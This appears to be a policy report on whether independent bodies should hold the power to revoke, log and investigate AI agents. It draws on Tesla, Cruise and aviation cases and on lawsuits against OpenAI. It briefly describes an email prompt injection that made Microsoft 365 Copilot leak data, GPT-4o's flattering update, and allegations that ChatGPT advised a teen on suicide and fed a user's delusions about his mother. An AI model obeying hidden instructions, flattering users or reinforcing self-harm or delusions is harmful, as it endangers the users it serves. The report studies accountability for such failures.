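# Who should operate the revocation, audit and attribution systems for AI

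## The three functions and the conflict of interest

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, with limited human supervision. Businesses already use agents to process documents, answer customers, write code and buy supplies, and many rent them from other firms. In this report, the operator is the company that runs an AI system, whether or not it built the system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own work.

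When an agent does harm, people need to stop it, find out what it did and determine why. Revocation means withdrawing a system's permission, credentials or ability to act. An audit log records what a system did so that others can reconstruct events. An audit, which draws on that log, examines a system or company against stated criteria and ends in a signed opinion. Failure attribution means determining what caused a failure and who is responsible for it. The agent's operator usually cuts off the agent, keeps the log and writes up the cause. The operator therefore controls much of the evidence that a customer, court or regulator would use to judge it. The question is which of these jobs, if any, someone else should do.

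### One false invoice

Suppose a furniture maker rents an AI agent from an operator to pay its suppliers. One morning a fraudster emails an invoice for $48,000 that looks like the usual one from the timber yard but lists a different bank account. The agent matches it to an open order and pays. Twenty minutes later the operator's monitoring software raises an alert about the new account. The employee on duty could suspend the agent immediately but decides to investigate first, and suspends it that evening, after it has made two more payments to the same account. The furniture maker learns of the fraud seven weeks later, when the timber yard asks for its money. By then the operator, which held the only full log, has deleted it on schedule and kept a short summary. In its incident report, the operator blames the customer for the loss because the customer had let the agent pay up to $50,000 without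 approval.

The operator earns fees while the agent runs, and halting it over a false alarm angers the customer. If other customers use the same version, the operator must also decide whether to halt theirs. A late halt costs the furniture maker money but, at least at first, costs the operator nothing. Even an honest employee who has seen forty harmless alerts that month will reasonably check the forty-first before shutting down a customer's payments, and the company has little reason to train its staff to halt the agent first.

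Deleting logs also looks innocent, because storage costs money and business customers ask for confidentiality. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. But someone investigating the false invoice would want the agent's instructions, the email it read, the text of its reasoning, the records of the software around it and the time of each step. If the operator doesn't keep these records, nobody can later use them to show that it was at fault.

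The operator then writes the report, where it has the most discretion, because an incident like this has several true causes. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information it encountered) and cognitive errors (a misreading or a bad decision). Here, the approval limit was too high, the invoice was a good forgery, and the agent did not compare the bank account with the one on file. The operator had sold the agent without such a check. The operator could report only the approval limit and omit the missing check without making a false statement. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have "poor incentives to share some of their findings externally".

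Outsiders can learn only a limited amount about an AI incident without the operator's records. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Working from public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed both the email and the leak. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it and complied anyway, and they lacked the data to judge whether the fix was adequate. Microsoft may have had good reason not to publish more, since details of a flaw can help other attackers, but that is a reason to show the records to an investigator in confidence rather than withhold them from everyone.

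### Whose action, and whose fault

People use "attribution" for two different tasks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, separates principal attribution from causal attribution. Principal attribution ties an agent's action to the person or organisation that authorised it. Causal attribution identifies which agent, and which step, produced the outcome. Failure attribution needs causal attribution, because principal attribution only identifies who authorised the action.

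Reid and colleagues give an example similar to the false invoice. A buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to the intended $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. Everybody knows whose agent it was, but the cause could be either the buyer's mistake or the software's failure to recheck the limit. Reid and colleagues blame the software, but someone with an interest in the answer could write a credible report blaming either.

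Sometimes knowing who gave the instruction does settle who is responsible. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user. The operator is then right to hold the customer responsible, but needs a credible record of who told the agent to do what, so a log that outsiders can trust protects honest operators too. In other cases nobody can identify a cause. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which causal attribution fails among several agents: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or there was no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two problems, but moving the records to an outside body would not help with the third.

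*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside an agent and shape its dealings with the world. It gives this infrastructure three functions. The first is attribution, which mostly means tying actions and properties to agents and people. This includes linking an agent to a legal identity and issuing certificates about an agent's properties that the issuer can revoke. The second is shaping interactions, which includes "oversight layers" that let a person reject an agent's action. The third is responding to harm, through incident reports and tools for undoing what an agent did. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which improve road safety from outside the driver, unlike driver training. A bank or a public body could run some of these systems as well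 as the operator could.

### Interests that nobody has to disclose

A customer could at least take precautions if the operator had to declare its interests beforehand. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief from August, found that developers and deployers of agents, including companies that run agents for users, are not required to disclose their conflicts of interest and have no standard way to do so. The brief is mostly about shopping. Amazon's shopping agent, for instance, recommends and buys products, but its users don't learn how it weighs Amazon's own goods, margins and advertising partners against the alternatives.

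In their view, disclosure wouldn't solve the problem. It works when customers have the time and skill to evaluate what they read and can go elsewhere if they dislike it, and customers never see the options an agent passed over. They instead propose a legal duty of loyalty, which would require companies behind agents in high-stakes consumer settings to act in the user's best interests. This includes disclosing commercial ties, not steering users towards the companies' own products to the users' detriment, and getting users' consent before using the data collected for anything beyond the task.

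Such a duty would change what the operator may do, but the operator would still hold the log that a customer needs to prove disloyalty in court. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits won't be enough, because users can't see the breach and each one loses little. They also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but those reports would again be the company's own account of what happened. Their proposal covers only consumers, so the furniture maker would have to negotiate its own protection by contract.

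Independence here means freedom from the control, money and evidence of the party being judged. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants to its profession's ethics code, describes two forms of independence that auditors need. Independence in fact, which the guide calls independence "of mind", is a state of mind free from influence. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed third party would also regard the auditor as independent. The engineer who writes the operator's incident report may be independent in fact, but isn't independent in appearance, because the furniture maker can see that the operator pays the engineer's salary.

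The code lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. The operator's report on the false invoice is subject to at least the first three, because the operator may have to bear the loss, is reviewing its own design, and may soon have to defend that design in court. No safeguard is enough for some conflicts. IFAC's example is an auditor with a financial stake in the client, which the standards forbid. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has similar rules for public audits. Under its *Government Auditing Standards* (2002), auditors may not perform management functions or audit their own significant work. GAO also asks its own analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*.

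These rules apply to auditors, so an operator that investigates itself does not break them. By their standard, though, its report is the statement of an interested party. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades the degree of an auditor's independence by who controls the auditor, what technology it shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence.

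### Three ways to limit the operator's control

An outside body can operate a function itself. It can also leave the operation to the company and check the work. Or the operator can keep the function under rules that make tampering visible, for instance with a log built so that outsiders can detect later changes. For the furniture maker's agent, the choices might look like this:

| Function | An outside body operates it | An outside body checks it | The operator keeps it and tampering shows |
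|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The bank holds the payment credential and can cancel it | A tester plants fake invoices and times the response | Every alert and suspension gets a time stamp that the operator can't quietly change |
| Audit log | A separate firm stores the full record | An auditor compares samples with the bank's records | The operator keeps the record for a fixed period, and outsiders can detect edits |
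| Failure attribution | An outside investigator writes the report | A reviewer sees the evidence and signs or disputes the report | The operator must release the evidence along with its finding |

Reid and colleagues recommend testing human overseers by feeding known errors into the stream of decisions and counting how many the overseers catch. The planted invoices are adapted from this test. It suits revocation well because an auditor can learn little from a written suspension policy about what happens on a busy day.

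Making tampering visible is the least intrusive of the three remedies, but it does not guarantee that records are accurate or complete. Reid and colleagues note that when a company signs its records cryptographically, the signature commits the company to their accuracy but does not prove that the events took place. It also does not help with events the operator never recorded. A second log from a different source partly fills these gaps. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that the providers of the tools and services an agent uses can keep logs too, and often have their own reasons to. The furniture maker's bank, for example, would have the time, amount and destination of each payment, but not the agent's reason for making it.

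### The case for the operator, and the trouble with outsiders

Speed is the most obvious reason to leave the off switch with the operator. Agents act faster than people can follow, and a failure can spread through a group of them before anyone intervenes. The company that runs the agent, which Chan and colleagues call the "deployer", already has access to its inputs and outputs, so it can monitor them in real time and intervene without storing them. An agent may also have started other agents to do parts of its task. Whoever stops the first agent must also find and stop the others, which is hard even for the operator and harder for an outsider.

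The operator also knows the system better than anyone else does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but together had done harm. An outside investigator without the training records would have had little chance of finding the cause.

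Security is another reason to have one company run all three systems. A purchasing agent's log contains invoices, bank details and private correspondence, and a second copy gives thieves a second target. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, warns that leaked records of agents' activity could show attackers which agents are worth targeting. The last argument is liability. When one company runs everything, the furniture maker knows whom to sue. If an outside body can also shut the agent down, it and the company can each say the other should have done so. Chan and colleagues see a related danger in tools for undoing agents' actions, since developers have less reason to prevent mistakes when somebody else pays to reverse them.

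Speed and knowledge are reasons for the operator to have a switch and a log, but not to have the only ones. Liability favours putting a single party in charge, but clear liability is of limited use to a customer who can't prove what the company did. Commercial interest won't reliably lead companies to fix this. Chan and colleagues expect companies to build oversight tools because they make agents more usable, but to hesitate over controls that would cost them revenue, much as social media companies have not given users finer control over their feeds.

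Outside operators have their own problems, of which capture is the best documented. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies. It claimed to verify them but often made no checks, and a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Such a certifier is worse than none, because people are less careful when they see its seal. Outside control can also concentrate power. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, argues that if banks and shops accept agents only from certified companies, users will be under pressure to choose those companies, whose logging may be invasive and whose practices may suit a government or a captured regulator better than the user.

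Delay is harder to measure but predictable. An outside body that has to ask the operator what an alert means will usually be slower than the operator, and Reid and colleagues say that arbitrators who can cancel a bad transaction work only at human speed. In the furniture maker's case, the second and third payments would have gone out while the two organisations were still talking.

A switch that many companies share is also a new single point of failure. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. This could happen because the protocol that directs internet traffic gives networks no way to verify one another's claims about routes. A verifiable version exists, but Chan and colleagues report that adoption has been slow because a network gains little from adopting it until enough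 others have. A badly designed off switch for agents could stay in use for years for the same reason.

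## Tesla and Cruise: crash records held by the manufacturer

Self-driving and partly self-driving cars have produced some of the best-documented disputes over operators' records, because a serious crash brings in police, regulators and courts that can demand evidence. In Florida, a family suing Tesla over a death spent more than a year asking for crash data that Tesla said it did not have. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along the street. The state agency that licensed the taxi says it learned of the dragging from another agency.

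### The snapshot from Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible for the car. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and crashed into an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

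After a crash like this, the car's Autopilot computer gathers its data into a package that Tesla calls a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the computer normally compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's servers then unpack it and index the files under two numbers, one for the Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's software detected and what it was about to do.

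McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui in the Washington Post, reports that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. After that, Tesla, which had built the system, held the only copy not marked for deletion.

About two months later, David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, at a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. One ran the car's central screen, and the other was the Autopilot computer, which still held the snapshot. A Tesla technician copied what he could from the screen's computer onto Riso's thumb drive and told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla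 withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. An engineer who testified for the plaintiffs said that switching on the computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that can put the stored data at risk. The police had the evidence but had to ask the manufacturer to read it, and the attempt could have destroyed it.

The family and Angulo sued, and in May 2023 they began asking Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla handed over footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It searched its servers for the two index numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. A year later it told the court that it had nothing more to produce.

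In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. A joint inspection that October gave Tesla more log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs had meanwhile hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He objected strongly to Tesla's proposal to switch on the computer and see what it held. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

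### Careless or dishonest

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla as a punishment, or at least to treat the car's defect as proven. They alleged that Tesla had known about the data from the start, had steered the police investigator away from it and had tried to delete it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a member of Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy.

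Tesla admitted that it had the data all along, but called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" and called the affair a "perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because it helped Tesla's case.

In April 2025, Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that the evidence did not show that Tesla had wilfully withheld data or deliberately tried to destroy it. She also noted that the plaintiffs by then had everything they had asked for, three months before the trial. She therefore found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing the data, including their lawyers' and experts' fees.

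That ruling is the best available account of Tesla's intentions. But the plaintiffs could not tell whether Tesla's search had been careless or dishonest until they had found the data themselves. Before that, they had only Tesla's word that the package did not exist, and they could not search its servers. The sanction also gives a company little reason to search harder next time, because the formal penalty for failing to find the most important evidence in the case was paying the plaintiffs' costs of finding it.

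CleanTechnica (2025) reported that in a separate Florida lawsuit, before a different judge, Tesla produced 123,000 pages of test records in July 2025, long after two court orders from 2023. The judge found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of those orders.

### What the data proved

In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. It plans a path straight through where the couple are standing. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also argued that log data, which Tesla had produced late, would show that the car's radar picked up the SUV from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds.

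Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The snapshot established what the software had detected and when, but the jury still had to divide the blame between McGee, who wasn't looking, and the system that let him look away.

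In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. CBT News gives the total damages as $329 million, including $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owed a third. *Benavides v. Tesla*, on the website CarComplaints, breaks down Tesla's total of about $243 million into $19.47 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

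It is hard to say how much the missing data added to the verdict. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the jury should never have heard evidence about its handling of the data. According to the motion, Bloom had ruled that this conduct couldn't justify punitive damages, because what Tesla did with the data after the crash hadn't injured anybody. A person familiar with the company's thinking nevertheless told the Post that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, the jury imposed a penalty that the law didn't provide for, and companies can't plan for such penalties.

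Tesla's better argument is against the punitive damages themselves. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, a similar Autopilot case, because the system was state of the art, met industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. Before the trial, Bloom had distinguished that case because it seemed to lack evidence of what Tesla knew about the dangers. She upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it.

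Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief the same day, warning against a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending that summer.

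Whatever the appeals court decides, the plaintiffs won the argument over the data because a second copy had survived outside Tesla's control, largely by luck. The police had kept the parts, the deleted files were still readable, and the lawyers could afford to search for them. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract it from a car that crashed today. Tighter access can protect owners' privacy, since the data also reveals where they go, but it makes the next family more dependent on Tesla's own search. Families who sue over deaths linked to chatbots similarly depend on the defendant's records.

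### Three weeks in San Francisco

Unlike Tesla in Key Largo, Cruise needed a permit to put its cars on the road without a driver. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued that permit and could suspend it, so a public authority held the power of revocation.

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi hit the woman and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

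Most of what is publicly known about Cruise's response comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The police let Cruise take the taxi back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video. The taxi's full recording became available at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28 am, when the rest of the data had finished uploading. In the meantime, staff were cutting shorter clips.

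| Video | What it showed | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | The collision, but not the dragging | Police received a copy that night |
| 21 seconds, a slowed-down version of the same footage | Stopped just before the taxi hit the woman | Journalists |
| 12 seconds | The Nissan's impact and the woman landing in front of the taxi | No regulator, on the balance of the evidence |
| 4 seconds | Only the Nissan's impact | No regulator, as far as Quinn Emanuel could find |
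| 45 seconds, from nine cameras | The whole event, including the dragging | City transport, police and fire officials saw it clearly; federal regulators got a copy within hours; the DMV disputes that it saw all of it |

More than 100 Cruise employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The briefers planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself", and then answer questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise told the mayor's office, the DMV or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, that the taxi had dragged the woman.

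They did explain that the Nissan had caused the crash. Some early news stories had blamed the taxi, and Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting them. At 1:22 am the head of government affairs had suggested opening the briefings with the four-second clip to "establish clear fault of human driver". That was true, and the police also found the Nissan's driver most at fault. But the explanation covered only the first of the two things that had happened to the woman, and Cruise's software was involved in the second. The operator in the false-invoice example similarly left out its own part.

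The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, had shown a video that omitted it, and had impeded oversight by leaving the DMV to learn of it from another agency. Cruise's employees said they had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel could not settle the matter because a forensic review of Cruise's systems did not show which video the DMV had seen.

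The suspension shows the value of giving a public agency the power of revocation. The DMV did not need Cruise's agreement, and it acted while the company's managers were still arguing that their car had not caused the crash. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and the DMV held several more meetings with Cruise in that time, even though the company had had video of the crash since the first night. A permit condition requiring Cruise to hand over the full recording within hours would have avoided both the delay and the later dispute over what the DMV had been able to see.

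### An investigation commissioned by the company

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the public. They also published internal messages that embarrassed senior managers. Cruise accepted the criticism, apologised and admitted that it "fell woefully short" of its own expectations (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*).

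The firm's findings were more favorable to Cruise on the question that mattered most for its legal position, whether its leaders or employees had tried to mislead regulators. The firm found that the evidence "does not establish" that they had. It had not interviewed the regulators, who could best describe what they had heard and seen, and its report listed this as a limitation.

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, were both clients of the law firm and both paid for its report. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors' own and barely covers dealings between the two companies. An engineering consultancy, Exponent, separately analyzed the technical cause, but that analysis was also part of Cruise's response. By the accounting profession's test, neither the law firm nor Exponent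 was independent in appearance.

Public investigators reached a harsher result. In January 2024 General Motors disclosed inquiries by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to another Fortune (2024) article. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors to defer its prosecution, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors who didn't work for Cruise had obtained an admission of what its own lawyers at Quinn Emanuel had said the evidence did not establish. The admission does not prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong about any particular employee, and companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial.

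California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger rides, could have fined Cruise up to $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000 and eventually settled for $112,500. These were small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit did Cruise far more harm, and within months the company replaced its senior management and cut its workforce.

### What companies must report

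Cruise filed the federal reports that got it into trouble under an order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The order requires carmakers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, whether the system is driver-assistance, like Autopilot, or fully driverless, like Cruise's. In 2023 companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports and included it in its 30-day report, after the DMV had suspended the permit.

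NHTSA relaxed the order in its third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a car needed a tow.

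The order makes it an offence to leave out something important, and without the order NHTSA would have had a much weaker case against Cruise. But the company still writes the report, so the agency will look for an omission only if it has some other reason to suspect one. Any scheme that starts with the company's own account has this weakness, including the European Union's rules on serious AI incidents.

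Regulators are better off when their own people witness the failure. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported the company's reply that there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets. It also cited its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

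California's restriction on Waymo was narrower than the Cruise suspension. A narrower power is easier to use, because a regulator that can only shut down a whole service will hesitate over a problem that affects one kind of road. The highway patrol also saw what happened, so the state did not have to wait for Waymo's account. Waymo's safety figures may well be right but, by contrast, they come from the company whose permit is at stake.

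### How aviation does it

Aviation gives these jobs to separate bodies. US airliners must carry crash-protected recorders that store dozens of measurements and cockpit sound. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of both the industry and its regulator, takes custody of the recorders and reads them in its own laboratory. It then publishes a finding of probable cause. Another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, has the power to ground aircraft, so the investigators have no earlier decision of their own to defend.

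The manufacturer and the airline take part because investigators need people who know the aircraft. Their engineers help collect the facts and may submit their own conclusions, but the board writes the analysis and keeps the parties' lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. This arrangement answers much of the argument that only the operator understands its system well enough to investigate it. If the Key Largo car had been an aircraft, Riso would not have had to take its computer to the manufacturer and depend on the company's cooperation.

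The board can also investigate road crashes, though it chooses only a few. In July 2026 it explained one in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The board's finding may have prevented another long argument about Autopilot, because many people would have had good reason to doubt the same statement from Tesla.

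Copying this model for AI would be expensive. Airline accidents are rare enough for a small agency to spend a year or more on each, but AI agents may produce thousands of minor failures a day, so a public board could investigate only the worst. The board's findings also don't determine who pays damages, because federal law keeps its reports out of those lawsuits, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. Tesla noted that Bloom had kept the board's probable-cause findings about Autopilot from the jury. Injured people therefore still need access to the underlying data.

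Even the NTSB cannot use records that were never made or have been erased. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The cockpit recorder held only two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Boeing had no paperwork for the factory job in which workers removed and reinstalled the panel. The board established that the panel's bolts were missing, but it never found out who had left them off.

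## OpenAI: chat records in lawsuits over deaths

When someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the conversations are on the company's servers, not in police custody like the wreck in Key Largo. Relatives can read them only if they can get into the user's account. The company also holds records that users never see: what its safety software flagged, whether an employee reviewed it, which version of the model was running, and what tests had shown before release. Relatives need the conversations to prove what the chatbot told the user, and the internal records to prove what the company knew and could have done about it.

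The plaintiffs in two lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started with very different access to the chat records. Adam Raine's parents had read his conversations before they sued, while the estate of Suzanne Adams had only the fragments that her son had put online. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT helped cause the deaths.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had advised their son on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Their lawyers promised to prove that OpenAI had rushed the product to market for profit. The claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* include defective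 design, failure to warn and negligence, all of which attribute the death to the company's product and decisions.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents also alleged that OpenAI had internally documented the themes of Adam's conversations and could have stopped them or sent them to a human reviewer. They said it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The conversations alone can't prove these allegations, because they don't show which alerts, if any, reached an employee.

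OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also cited his statement to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's reading. It also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

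Both sides could be quoting the chats accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still do what the parents allege in other messages. Adam's earlier history does not by itself clear OpenAI, because California law requires only that a cause be a substantial factor in the harm. A jury would have to read the conversations to decide how much they added to the danger Adam was already in.

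The Raines can dispute OpenAI's reading of the chat records line by line. So can Charbel Habib, who is also suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in Lebanon. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's ChatGPT sessions. He did not have to rely on OpenAI for that count, whatever it proves.

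### The estate of Suzanne Adams

Police concluded that Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother, as Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiff is a bank acting as her executor, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. It also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor.

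Adams was not the user, so her estate had no account to open, but Soelberg had posted hours of video in which he scrolled through his chats. In the passages the estate quotes, ChatGPT wrote that people were targeting him because of his divine powers and that a printer in the house was probably tracking his movements. Dataconomy reported that ChatGPT also suggested that either his mother was knowingly protecting the printer or somebody had conditioned her to keep it switched on.

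None of the public chats specifically discusses killing her or himself, according to Lawrenceburg Now's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in Connecticut deaths*. The estate says OpenAI declined its request for the full chat history, citing a separate confidentiality agreement.

The missing chats would help OpenAI if they contain nothing worse than the videos do, but they would make the estate's case much stronger if Soelberg told ChatGPT what he was planning. The public chats are a poor guide to the rest because Soelberg chose them while he was delusional. OpenAI can read the missing chats, while the estate has to draft its claims and consider any settlement without knowing what they contain.

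When the estate sued, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but it did not name another cause. The obvious alternative is Soelberg's own illness. To separate its effect from ChatGPT's, an investigator would want to see how his messages and the chatbot's replies changed over the months, which a handful of clips can't show.

### Twelve cases on hold

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined both suits with ten others in a single San Francisco proceeding. Other families had asked for this and OpenAI supported their request, but the Raines and Adams's executor opposed it. Murphy's order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all twelve cases until a new judge could take them over. He told the parties to keep negotiating over outstanding requests for evidence but barred them from asking a judge to settle those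 disputes in the meantime. He did not decide which of Soelberg's chats the estate may see.

The lawyers who proposed combining the cases expected to search terabytes of data and question many witnesses, and a dozen families could share that cost. But a family that already had its evidence, or needed only one man's chat history, now had to wait for the others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, helped file four more suits and expected them to join the group.

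### Privacy, context and terms of use

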